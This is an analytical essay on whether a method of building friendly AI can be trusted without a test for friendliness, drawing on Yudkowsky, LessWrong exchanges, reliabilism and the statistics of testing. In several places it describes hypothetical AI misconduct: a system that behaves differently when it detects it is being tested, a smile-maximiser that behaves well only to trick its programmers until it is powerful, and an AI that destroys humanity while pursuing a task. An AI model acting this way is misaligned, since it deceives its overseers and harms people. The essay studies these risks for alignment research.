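# Verifying a process for building friendly AI without a test for friendliness

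## The question, the terms and the two positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, coined the term "friendly AI" for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. There is no agreed definition of friendliness that engineers could use to check a system. Some people think a sound method of construction would produce a friendly AI even if nobody could tell by inspecting it that it was friendly. They point to neural networks, which people use with confidence although hardly anyone can read their inner workings. Others reply that this confidence comes from testing the networks on cases with known answers. Without a way to recognise friendliness, they say, nobody can run such a test on a friendly AI or on the method for building one.

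### What "friendly" meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used "friendly AI" to mean "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system past that point, including those far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a solution might work for a while but would then fail completely. The definition refers to outward behaviours that a human would roughly call friendly, not to any particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

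Yudkowsky largely left open which behaviours those are, remarking that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers. He resolved part of the disagreement by making the answer depend on facts. If one party on a planet fights for driving on the left and another for driving on the right, but both underneath want fewer accidents, a friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side in fact produces fewer, and no programmer has to settle the matter beforehand. The remaining disagreement is harder to resolve. Yudkowsky wanted a perfect Friendly AI to do the friendly thing even if one programmer had the wrong idea of it, and a "truly perfect" one to do so even if all of them did. Much of the difficulty of testing comes from this requirement, because the makers' opinions cannot be the standard for judging a machine that is meant to be right where they are wrong.

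In 2004 Yudkowsky made this ambition more definite in a paper on coherent extrapolated volition. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want under those conditions, so far as people's wishes then agree, and act on that. This makes the judge of friendliness an idealised human, whom nobody can consult, instead of the ordinary human who would "roughly call" a behaviour friendly.

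During the 2010s researchers largely replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "alignment", so "aligned AI" is now the nearest equivalent. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing, because an AI is always aligned with someone in particular. An AI could be well aligned with the company that runs it and still do a good deal of harm to everyone else, which Yudkowsky's term excludes. The dispute over trusting a process is about Friendly AI in his sense, a powerful AI whose goals and effects are good for people.

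### Process, product and criterion

The process is everything that people do to make an AI: the design, the training data, the training method and the checks along the way. The product is the finished system. Its behaviour is what it says and does, and this is less than the whole product, since a system may have tendencies that it has had no occasion to show. A criterion is any means of telling a friendly product from an unfriendly one, whether a definition or simply a reliable ability to recognise the thing. Someone who trusts an AI because of how people made it, and not because of anything they found on inspecting it, relies on process-level assurance. ("Process supervision" in machine learning means something else, namely scoring the steps of a model's reasoning.)

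Engineers also distinguish verifying a system, which means checking that it meets its specification (the written statement of what it is supposed to do), from validating it, which means checking that it does what people want. In a stock example that Yudkowsky discusses, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, and the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. If it then printed a correct proof, it would pass verification against the request but fail validation. An engineer needs only the specification to verify a system, but needs some understanding of what people want to validate it. If what they want is friendliness, validation therefore requires a criterion for friendliness.

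Yudkowsky argues that the example moves an audience only because everyone, including the sceptic telling the story, already knows that the behaviour is unfriendly. People can therefore recognise some unfriendliness without a definition. "We have no criterion" may mean that people have no definition of friendliness, that they can't recognise it, or that they could recognise it but never get to examine enough cases. What is in dispute depends on which of these is meant.

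The lack of a definition of friendliness is the least serious problem. People can label photographs of cats without being able to define a cat in terms of pixels, and the labelled photographs are enough to test a program that sorts them. If friendliness were like that, testers could proceed without a definition. Stipulating one would not help much anyway, as a LessWrong thread called *Definition of AI Friendliness* illustrates. Its opening post proposed scoring the impact of an AI's acts, with 1 for a badly chosen song, 99 for killing a human and 99,999 for killing all humans. That makes killing everyone only about a thousand times as bad as killing one person. Most readers will see at once that this is wrong, though few could supply the right number. One commenter objected that people fail to identify everything they care about even in a single decision, let alone in all circumstances and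 averaged over humanity. The poster's reply, which was better than the proposal, asked how anyone will track progress without a measurable way of identifying friendliness.

Being unable to recognise friendliness is much worse. A person could watch everything an AI does indefinitely and still not know whether it is friendly. Extrapolated volition leads towards this position, since an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more will sometimes do things that actual people object to, and so will an AI that has misread their wishes. The inability can be partial. Yudkowsky counts Hollywood's murderous machines as obviously unfriendly, along with most scenarios in which an AI kills someone, and few would disagree. A test based on such judgements can reject bad candidates, but passing it shows only that a candidate is not bad in the ways people know how to spot.

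When the shortage is of cases, people can recognise a friendly outcome but do not see enough cases. The AI may gain powers in use that it lacked in the laboratory, its plans may take decades to play out, or a bad outcome may leave nobody to record it. People therefore need a reason to think that the cases they examined resemble the ones they did not. This problem is difficult but more familiar, because they have at least some recognised successes to reason from.

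### The exchange under the Chalmers post

Most of these difficulties came up, sometimes under other names, in an argument on LessWrong around the beginning of 2011. The paper that prompted it was *The Singularity* (2010), in which the philosopher of mind David Chalmers examined the idea that machines more intelligent than humans would design still more intelligent machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. A post entitled *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"* summarised the paper, including its ideas on how people might constrain such machines. According to the post, Chalmers expected an AI that grew out of the emulation of a human brain to begin with something like human values. He thought that programming friendly values in directly might be feasible, and he worried about an AI produced by evolutionary algorithms. In each case he was judging an AI that nobody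 has seen by the process that would produce it.

In the comments, someone who had worked in software testing suggested training an AI to grasp its designers' ideals, as engineers train machines to recognise handwriting, rather than programming the skill in. Engineers could also train the AI to ask for clarification whenever a case was ambiguous. The tester later described this as an extended period in which the AI would question people about their values and perhaps run experiments on them, as psychologists and game theorists do. A second commenter, who defended Yudkowsky's approach, replied with links to essays in which Yudkowsky argues against this proposal. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's idea of what is right to start from the state of human brains rather than from people's own accounts of their morals, which he regarded as noisy guesses. The AI might scan the brains neuron by neuron or infer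 their state from behaviour with superhuman precision.

The tester found the scanning proposal hard to take seriously, because it was unclear how anyone would become convinced that scanning a person can reveal more about what they want than introspection can. Suppose the AI reports that the tester secretly wants to murder one parent and sleep with the other, and the tester denies it. The report might be correct, or a bug might have caused it, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. The tester thought that an AI would have to keep asking questions for at least the first ten thousand scans or so, and that nobody would trust values extrapolated from scans until scanning had outperformed introspection for decades.

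The defender did not deny that the person and the machine would disagree. The defender wrote that one has to make sure the AI predictably gives the better answer even then, and that some of the questions cannot be put to a human at all. The defender asked the tester to assume a perfect working simulation of oneself. The tester refused, because the tester was inclined to take a proposal less seriously once it involved magic.

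The defender replied that such an assumption is safe in a philosophical argument, then made the point most important to the dispute: "You make AI correct on strong theoretical grounds". On this view, tests only check that the theory's assumptions hold, and only where one can expect such a check to be possible.

The tester objected that the argument was not a philosophical one. What is right and wrong may be a question for philosophy, but what people believe about it is a question for psychology, how brains represent those beliefs is a question for neuroscience, and how anyone will know that the AI has got them right is a question for quality control. In the same comment, the tester tried to put the defender's point about theory into engineering terms. The programmers would program the AI to be a good scientist instead of supplying the neuroscience needed to interpret a brain scan. They could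 prove that it was a good scientist because the program would be simple and because people understand the theory of knowledge well enough to specify correctly how a scientist behaves and verify the program against that specification. The AI would design the scanner itself and run the experiments to calibrate its models of the brain. People would only need to spot-check the science, since they would already know that a good scientist had done it. The tester called this "actually a pretty good argument" and promised to think about it. The defender thought this version was much closer to correct, but doubted that "scientist" was the right word and admitted having no idea what kind of system could fill that role.

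Under the restatement, the theoretical route would require people to recognise good science, which they have long practice in judging, instead of friendliness, which they may be unable to recognise. This does not fully resolve the case of the murdered parent. The claim that a certain brain holds certain values would be one of the AI's scientific findings, and a person who spot-checks it still has little except introspection to compare it with. Confidence in that finding has to come from the proof and from the AI's record on other questions.

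Other commenters doubted that anyone could carry out such a plan. One said that if the plan had to wait for a full-brain scanner, other kinds of AI would almost certainly arrive first. The tester, who had worked on automated proofs of program correctness, wanted an AI's ethics and theory of knowledge written in a formal language, so that their meaning could not change when the AI rewrote its own code. The tester could see how to prove things about a learning algorithm, but not about the data values it produces, and thought that a precise definition of ethics would have to cover humans, civilisation and a huge set of other concepts.

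In another LessWrong comment, rwallace was scornful of both theory and inspection. He or she put the chance of deducing a full design by armchair thought before implementing anything at zero, "to as many decimal places as makes no difference". This was on a list of techniques that rwallace said were known not to work for other software, including verifying the correctness of "an arbitrarily inscrutable blob" after the fact and creating the end product by throwing computing power at a brute-force search. The claim about search has held up poorly. Training a large neural network is a guided search rather than a brute-force one, but it uses enormous computing power and produces working software that nobody can read, and such software is now the norm.

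### The two arguments

Those who would trust the process can put their case in four steps.

P1. People can have good reason to trust a system whose workings they cannot follow.

P2. That reason can lie in how people made the system, and not in an inspection of the finished thing.

P3. People can have good reason to believe that a process produces friendly AI, even if nobody at any stage can tell a friendly AI from an unfriendly one.

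P4. Therefore people can have good reason to trust an AI to be friendly even if nobody could recognise its friendliness.

Their critics reason as follows.

R1. People have good reason to trust a process to produce things with a certain property only if someone has checked results of that process, or of relevantly similar processes, for that property.

R2. Checking a result for friendliness takes a criterion of friendliness.

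R3. Nobody has a criterion of friendliness.

R4. Therefore nobody has good reason to trust any process to yield friendly AI.

The example of neural networks supports P1 and lends some support to P2. It doesn't support P3, because people scored those networks on held-out tests, using cases that were not in the training data and whose answers they took to be correct. A critic can therefore accept P1 and P2 without giving up their own position. P4 also depends on the easily missed assumption that the builders actually carried out the process they had reason to trust.

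The two sides disagree about P3 and R1. R1 is false if a theory or a proof can give good grounds for trusting a process where no one has ever checked a result for friendliness, and the defender in the LessWrong thread was in effect assuming that it can. R1 is a strong claim, and the first bridge of a new design seems to be a counterexample, since engineers let traffic onto it before any bridge of that design has a record. A critic will answer that the theory of structures was tested on thousands of other bridges, which is why R1 allows for checks on processes "relevantly like" the one in question. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as relevantly like. For example, the provably good scientist is a sound plan only if success in ordinary science is relevantly like success in reading values out of brains.

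R3 is ambiguous. If people lack only a definition, R3 is false, because a reliable ability to recognise friendliness already counts as a criterion. If they lack only enough cases, R3 is also false, and the critics have to rely on R1 and on the checks that nobody has been able to make. R3 is fully true only if people could not recognise friendliness even with all the relevant information. Even then, a substitute could be possible, such as people's approval of the result, which LessWrong commenters debated in 2014.

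## How testing can justify trust in a system nobody understands

People's trust in a neural network that nobody understands usually rests on a statistical argument, even if they have never seen it written out. The argument's great strength is that it doesn't require knowing what happens inside the network.

### A held-out test, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a program misses or invents fractures in X-ray images. The testers first decide which cases they care about, such as the X-rays the emergency department will take next year. They can't sample those yet, so they draw recent X-rays at random and assume that the two groups are alike. They leave out every image the builders used in training, because a program that had only memorised those images and their answers would score perfectly on them but be useless for new patients.

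The testers then establish the right answer for each image without using the program, for example from follow-up scans. They hide the answers from the program and preferably from its builders too. If 100 programs each guessed by coin toss on the same 100 images, the best of them would probably get about 62 right. A builder who tries many versions on one test set and reports only the best score inflates the result in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

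The program reads the images and the testers count its errors. If it gets 50 wrong out of 1,000, their best estimate of its error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. With 500 errors in 10,000 images, the interval narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

These figures would be the same for a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a radiologist. They would also be the same whatever keeps people from looking inside. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are too complex for anyone to follow and models that a company keeps secret, such as a program that courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. An outsider with enough cases and correct answers can measure the error rate of either kind.

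### What a clean record shows

Testers of a dangerous system hope to find no failures. They assume that the trials are independent and that the system has the same chance p of failing on each one. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The testers want the largest p for which n trials without a failure would not be surprising, and by convention a result is surprising if its chance was below 5%. They therefore solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3 and the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

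After 10,000 clean trials the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the system a million times a day, that allows 300 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials don't show that. The testers would need 3 million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure a day. One failure among the 10,000 trials would raise the limit from 0.03% to about 0.047%.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that the failure rate lies below the limit. To calculate that probability, the testers have to start from some opinion about the failure rate. If they start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, they get almost the same limit, and the chance that the next m trials will all be clean after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean trials,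 the chance that the next 10,000 will be clean is about a half, and the chance that the next million will be is about 1%. Someone who understands the design well may reasonably give much better odds, but the extra confidence comes from that understanding rather than from the trials.

Testing alone therefore can't show that a failure rate is very low. Suppose a regulator requires that an aircraft's flight-control program fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the same rule, the engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night. If they correct a fault, they have a new program and strictly speaking have to start counting again. A simulator that runs faster than real time shortens the wait only if the simulated flights are like real ones, which the engineers can't find out from the simulator.

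They might instead install two separately written programs, so that the aircraft is in danger only when both fail in the same hour. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in ten billion hours. Testing each program for that failure rate of once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 clean hours, or about four months with a hundred copies. But the failures may not be independent. Two teams of programmers may misunderstand the same requirement or overlook the same unusual situation, and then the programs will fail together much more often. To rule that out by testing, the engineers would again need three billion hours. Without those hours, they rely on a belief about how the two teams worked, which is a kind of process-level assurance.

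Someone who worries that a powerful AI might do irreversible harm even once faces the same problem as the regulator, or a worse one, because the regulator can at least recognize a crash.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

The practice of trusting tested systems fits process reliabilism, a theory that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Beliefs from perception and memory are justified because these processes produce few errors, unlike wishful thinking and hasty generalisation. A person can therefore be justified in believing that there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about optic nerves. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too,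 but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck is no reason to expect another.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations. A simulation runs through more steps than anyone could examine in a lifetime. If people had to follow every step to be justified in believing a result, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified when the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, argue similarly that a medical algorithm's reliability gives doctors a reason to trust its results even when they cannot see how it reached them.

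Durán and Formanek also changed Goldman's theory in a way that matters for friendly AI. In the original version, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know that it is. By that standard, people could be justified in trusting a friendly AI because the method that produced it was reliable, even if nobody could find that out. This would be little help to whoever had to decide whether to switch the AI on. In the amended version, a researcher who relies on a method of checking simulations must be able to give reasons for thinking that the method is reliable. Those reasons may depend on other methods, which need reasons in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

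Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reasons to trust a program's results. Researchers can verify the program against its mathematical model and validate its results against the world. They can also build several different models to see whether all of them produce the same result, use techniques with a record of success, and draw on experts. Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation well above expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own, but they accept that climate scientists have to rely on it because data for validation are scarce.

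Comparing models seems to be the only method that could work without known answers. Durán and Formanek's example is a study of influenza in Italy that compared a model of individual people with a model of whole populations linked by travel. The two models' predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but the second model's estimate of the number of people affected was 5–10% higher. Such agreement is some evidence that the timing does not depend on the quirks of one model. It is weaker evidence that the timing is right, since the models could share a mistake, and researchers would have to compare them with an actual epidemic to find out.

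### A high score for the wrong thing

Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning, and his main example is a warning against trusting a test score alone. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photographs showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly. The measure is actually the chance that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, but the result is impressive either way.

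As a sensible control, Wu and Zhang also assigned the two labels to the photographs at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, so the original network had learned some real difference between the two sets of photographs and had not just memorised noise. Wu and Zhang went further and claimed to have found a law about the faces of people who are not criminals.

Durán still calls the network unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang neither built these into the network nor connected their result to any established knowledge of crime. He argues that an algorithm's reliability has to rest on more than its technical performance, and that its builders' use of scientific concepts and the scrutiny of other researchers also count. He concedes that he has not worked out which indicators apply in a given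 case or how to weigh them when they conflict.

His verdict on the network seems right, but one can reach it without rejecting the logic of the held-out test. Wu and Zhang's test measured very accurately how well their network could match the labels on photographs like theirs. But they had no evidence that the labels marked a property of faces called criminality, and testing on more photographs labeled the same way would not have provided any.

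### Rare errors and conflicting judgements

Another objection to reliabilism, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a few terrible errors can destroy trust in a system that is excellent on average. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5. The engineers had reused software that worked properly on Ariane 4, so anyone counting its successes before the launch would have called it reliable. About 37 seconds after launch, the number for the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software had for it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

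Durán defends reliabilism by tracing such errors to a fault in the grounds for trust, which may have been inadequate for new conditions, incorrect from the start, or incomplete. His example of incomplete grounds is NarxCare, an American system for monitoring prescriptions, which wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' medicines were listed under her name. When an error may be pure accident, he proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck.

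A reviewer of the article pointed out that engineers cannot always repeat the run, for example after a rocket has blown up. Durán replies that the Ariane failure belongs among the cases of incorrect grounds. That is fair, but engineers could tell only after they had lost the rocket. Humphreys's objection also shows a limit of the 3/n rule, which bounds how often a system fails but not how badly. When some failures are much worse than others, testers need to know the rate of the worst ones, which may be too rare to appear in any test they can run.

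Other work on computational reliabilism is more modest about what reliability gives a user. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), it gives reasons to use an output, but further evidence can overturn them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system and must decide which judgement to follow. It argues that reliabilism helps only if one of the two is demonstrably more reliable, and that such cases are rare and hard to establish. The software tester in the LessWrong thread had made a similar demand of brain scanning.

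### Which process is reliable?

Reliabilism has a long-standing problem that applies directly to the idea of "trust the process". In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that there is a maple nearby comes from a single sequence of events in the light, her eyes and her brain. Because that sequence happens only once, only a type of process can have a success rate, and the sequence belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by the shape of its leaves, which is more so. Because the window pane is solid, it is also a case of identifying a tree's species through a solid obstruction, which generally doesn't work.

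Someone who calls Smith's process reliable has to say which type of process they mean, and Conee and Feldman insist that the choice follow a principle. Picking the type after deciding whether the belief is justified is like predicting that "the suitable type" of horse will win and then identifying that type by looking at the winners. Conee and Feldman examine types drawn from common sense, from science and from the context of the conversation, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, argue that a statistical rule for choosing the type either gives no definite answer or makes reliability amount to nothing more than truth. For example, if one narrows the type until it contains only Smith's belief on that afternoon, the process is 100% reliable if she is right and 0% reliable if she is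 wrong.

The difficulty is manageable for a held-out test because the testers choose the type in advance. The type is the finished program, unchanged, working on cases drawn from a specified population. It may be a poor choice for some purposes, but it is definite, and the testers can draw as many cases as they can pay for.

Showing that a method of building AI is reliable is much harder. The method could be "training a neural network", "training a neural network of this size on these data", or "what this company did last spring", and these may have very different success rates. Each attempt to build a system is also only one trial of the method, however many questions the testers ask the system afterwards. The approximation 3/n is too rough for small numbers, so one has to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 exactly. If a method has produced only one system, and it is good, the upper limit on the method's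 failure rate is 95%. Ten good systems out of ten lower the limit to about 26%. To show that at least 99% of a method's products are good, one would need 299 systems and would have to establish that every one of them was good.

People trust a tested neural network mostly because they have checked how that network behaves. This trust extends to the method that produced it only to the extent that people have used the method many times and checked the results. Machine learning has such a record for tasks like recognising handwriting, where people have tested thousands of networks against known answers. Anyone who would trust a method for producing friendly AI has to explain why that record also covers friendliness.

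### Yudkowsky's objection to mysterious methods

Yudkowsky objected to the enthusiasm for neural networks that nobody understands in his December 2008 essay "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence". The essay was part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, an acquaintance praises neural networks because they solve problems although "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the networks work better. When the acquaintance suggests building an AI without understanding intelligence, Yudkowsky answers that even if this succeeded, the builder could not predict that the outcome would be good.

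He then lists several such proposals, including copying the brain part by part and running evolution on an enormous computer. He concedes that these two would eventually work. He objects that people adopt such plans to avoid the problem, as alchemists memorised recipes without any idea of chemistry, and that hopes formed without insight are usually unjustified. In *Artificial Addition*, he made fun of the same habit by imagining experts who argue about how to build a calculator without knowing how addition works. One expects success when computers match the brain, on 27 April 2031 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Another recommends neural networks, because people can train them to do things without knowing how the networks do them.

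Hanson thought Yudkowsky overrated insight, since some systems are a mass of details and can only be mastered by learning those details. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a reader objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though people do not understand them.

The following years supported the reader's view. Researchers trained ever larger networks without a theory of intelligence, and the results were far better than the comparison with alchemy suggested. AlphaFold, a neural network, can predict the shapes of proteins with atomic accuracy even where no similar structure is known, as Durán notes. The joke about the calculator and rwallace's dismissal of software made by brute-force search have both held up badly.

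The reason to believe AlphaFold's predictions is that biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction. AlphaFold's opacity is no part of that reason, so the essay is still right that ignorance explains nothing. Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that nobody can predict good results from a system without understanding it, because a held-out test lets people do that. But the test works only for results people can score, and in 2008 nobody could score "the outcome will be good".

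Understanding also helps with cases that nobody has tested. Yudkowsky used the example of flight, where an engineer who understands lift can see how a machine might fly without being much like a bird. Such an engineer can also say something about how a wing of a new shape will perform before anyone builds it, while someone who has only counted successful flights has to wait for a test.

### What the inference needs

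A good test result justifies trust in a system only if the testers had correct answers to score it against. For X-rays, testers can wait to find out whether the bone was broken. Wu and Zhang had labels, but for a different property from the one they claimed to detect. For friendliness, it is unclear where the correct answers would come from.

The test cases also have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States. But according to Durán, when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its results matched or came close to the best diagnoses of local doctors. He suggests that some algorithms are reliable only locally. Random sampling reduces the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't help if the testers sample from the wrong population. For an AI that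 will gain new powers after its release, the right population does not exist yet when it is tested.

Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Testers seldom think about this with an X-ray program, which cannot distinguish an examiner's image from a patient's. A more capable system may be able to distinguish a test from real use. If it then behaves differently, it has one failure rate under test and another in use, and 10,000 clean trials limit only the rate under test.

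## Why a test of friendliness needs a criterion

Critics of the comparison with neural networks point out that nobody can score a test without a criterion. A hospital's testers mark the fracture program right or wrong by comparing its answers with ones they already accept. The builders had already used the same kind of answers to label the training images and to score versions of the program when choosing among them. People can trust the program without knowing how it works only because somebody could tell whether a bone was broken.

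On this view, the critics' premise R2, that checking a result for friendliness requires a criterion of friendliness, just describes what scoring is. Anyone who disagrees with the critics has to find grounds for trust other than a test score, or show that a criterion is easier to find than it seems.

### When the scorers make mistakes

An imperfect criterion can still be useful, but its faults carry over into the result. Suppose the scorers are wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the program's answers differ from theirs in a fraction m, its measured error. Whenever the program is wrong, its answer either differs from the scorers' or repeats their mistake. Differences make up a fraction m of cases and repeated mistakes at most e, so the program's true error rate is at most m + e. If the measured error is 0.1% and the scorers are wrong 5% of the time, the true error rate could be as high as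 5.1%.

The program's true error rate can't be much lower than 5% either. The scorers are wrong in 5% of the cases and the program departs from them in only 0.1%, so it must repeat their mistakes in at least 4.9%. A nearly perfect score therefore means that the program has copied nearly all of the scorers' mistakes. A program that made no mistakes would have a measured error of 5% and would score worse than the one that copied them. Yudkowsky wants an AI that is right about friendliness where its programmers are wrong, but such an AI would lose marks for being right in those cases.

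A larger test reduces the uncertainty that comes from sampling but doesn't change e. Adding scorers may help. If three people each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. Disagreement reveals some of the error. When two scorers differ on 10% of the cases, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 5%. The cases where they agree reveal much less, because both may be wrong.

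To estimate e, the testers have to compare some of the scorers' answers with a better source. A hospital, for example, can compare what radiologists saw in an image with what surgeons found when they operated. It is hard to say what the better source would be for friendliness. If nobody knows how often people misjudge friendliness, e could be anything up to 100%, and a measured error of 0.1% puts no limit on the true error. People surely judge familiar acts such as theft or rescue fairly well, but they may misjudge plans whose effects they can't follow, and those are the plans for which they would most want a powerful AI.

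### Tanks and smiling faces

Even perfect answers may not show that a system has learned what its builders intended. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky tells a story about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks for the US Army. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly sorted all 100 of the photographs they had held back. When the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

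Yudkowsky warned that he had never found an original source for the story and that it might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and what the network had learned. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an influential one in 1992. The story most likely began at a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk on detecting tanks and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The talk may have described work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who processed their aerial photographs in a way that would have removed differences in overall brightness.

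The story is still a good illustration. The labels were all correct, so e was zero, and the network got a perfect score on the held-out test. Yet it was useless, because the test photographs had the same quirk as the training photographs. The Pentagon discovered the failure only because it could recognise a tank, and so knew which of its own photographs had tanks in them.

Yudkowsky points out that examples leave a great many concepts open. If pictures have three pixels, each black or white, there are eight possible pictures. A concept may include or exclude each one, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible concepts. If a teacher labels six of the pictures, four concepts still fit, because each of the other two may be included or excluded. Every unlabelled picture doubles the number of concepts that fit. Yudkowsky's own example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. It has 65,536 pixels,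 so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number. No collection of photographs could narrow them down to one. How the program classifies a new image depends on which concepts its learning method favours, which researchers call its inductive bias.

Yudkowsky was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested that simple machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Its training pictures might show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces, so the labels would fit both a concept that included molecular smiley faces and one that excluded them.

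Hibbard (2006) had already replied, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, that it was inconsistent to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered that classifying things as someone else would is harder than distinguishing them. A program can tell any two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in the pixels marks a photograph as a good example of anything. Hibbard replied that people understand one another because they broadly agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if its training rewarded it for agreeing with them. By then he had given up on building in a fixed ability to recognise happiness and wanted the machine to keep learning. He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever,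 so he thought making friendliness more likely was about the best anyone could do.

Hibbard had the stronger argument for cases on which people already agree, and he claimed no more than that. But technology keeps producing cases on which they don't. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether doctors should keep her alive. A machine could not learn whether ending her life support was murder from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, however well labelled, because nobody there had to consider such a case. A very powerful AI would produce many more such cases, and people would have to work out their opinions before they could label them.

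### What a model knows and what it does

Learned concepts have worked much better than *Magical Categories* suggested they would. Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero came close to this. It played millions of games against itself, trained a network on the results, used the network to guide a search through possible moves, and beat the strongest existing chess program. Today's language models use words such as "happy" and "cruel" much as people do, and can explain why a molecular smiley face is not what Hibbard had in mind.

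AlphaZero doesn't show that we can do without a criterion, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Language models suggest that a machine can learn much of what people mean by "good" from human writing, without anyone first defining it. But a model that knows what people value may still not act on that knowledge, just as a swindler can understand honesty very well and use that understanding to deceive people.

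Yudkowsky was not entirely consistent about which problem he meant. In *Magical Categories* he said the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" to the AI. People who share his worries now more often say that a powerful AI will know what humans value and not care. An example in the same essay fits this newer view. Suppose Hibbard's machine had learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. While it was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. A reader added that even while it was weak, the machine would have little reason to care about its programmers' few smiles and would behave well mainly to trick them.

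Testers can find out what a model knows by giving it cases to classify and comparing its answers with their own. An ordinary scored test like this reveals little about what the model will do when it has something to gain by acting otherwise. In *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research*, a 2018 LessWrong post, cousin_it warned against staking the future on an imitation of human values even if it passes many tests, because its behaviour may match for the wrong reasons. A commenter answered that if the imitation agreed exactly with people about which worlds are valuable, an AI guided by it would still bring about the outcomes they wanted. That is true, but a finite number of tests can't establish exact agreement.

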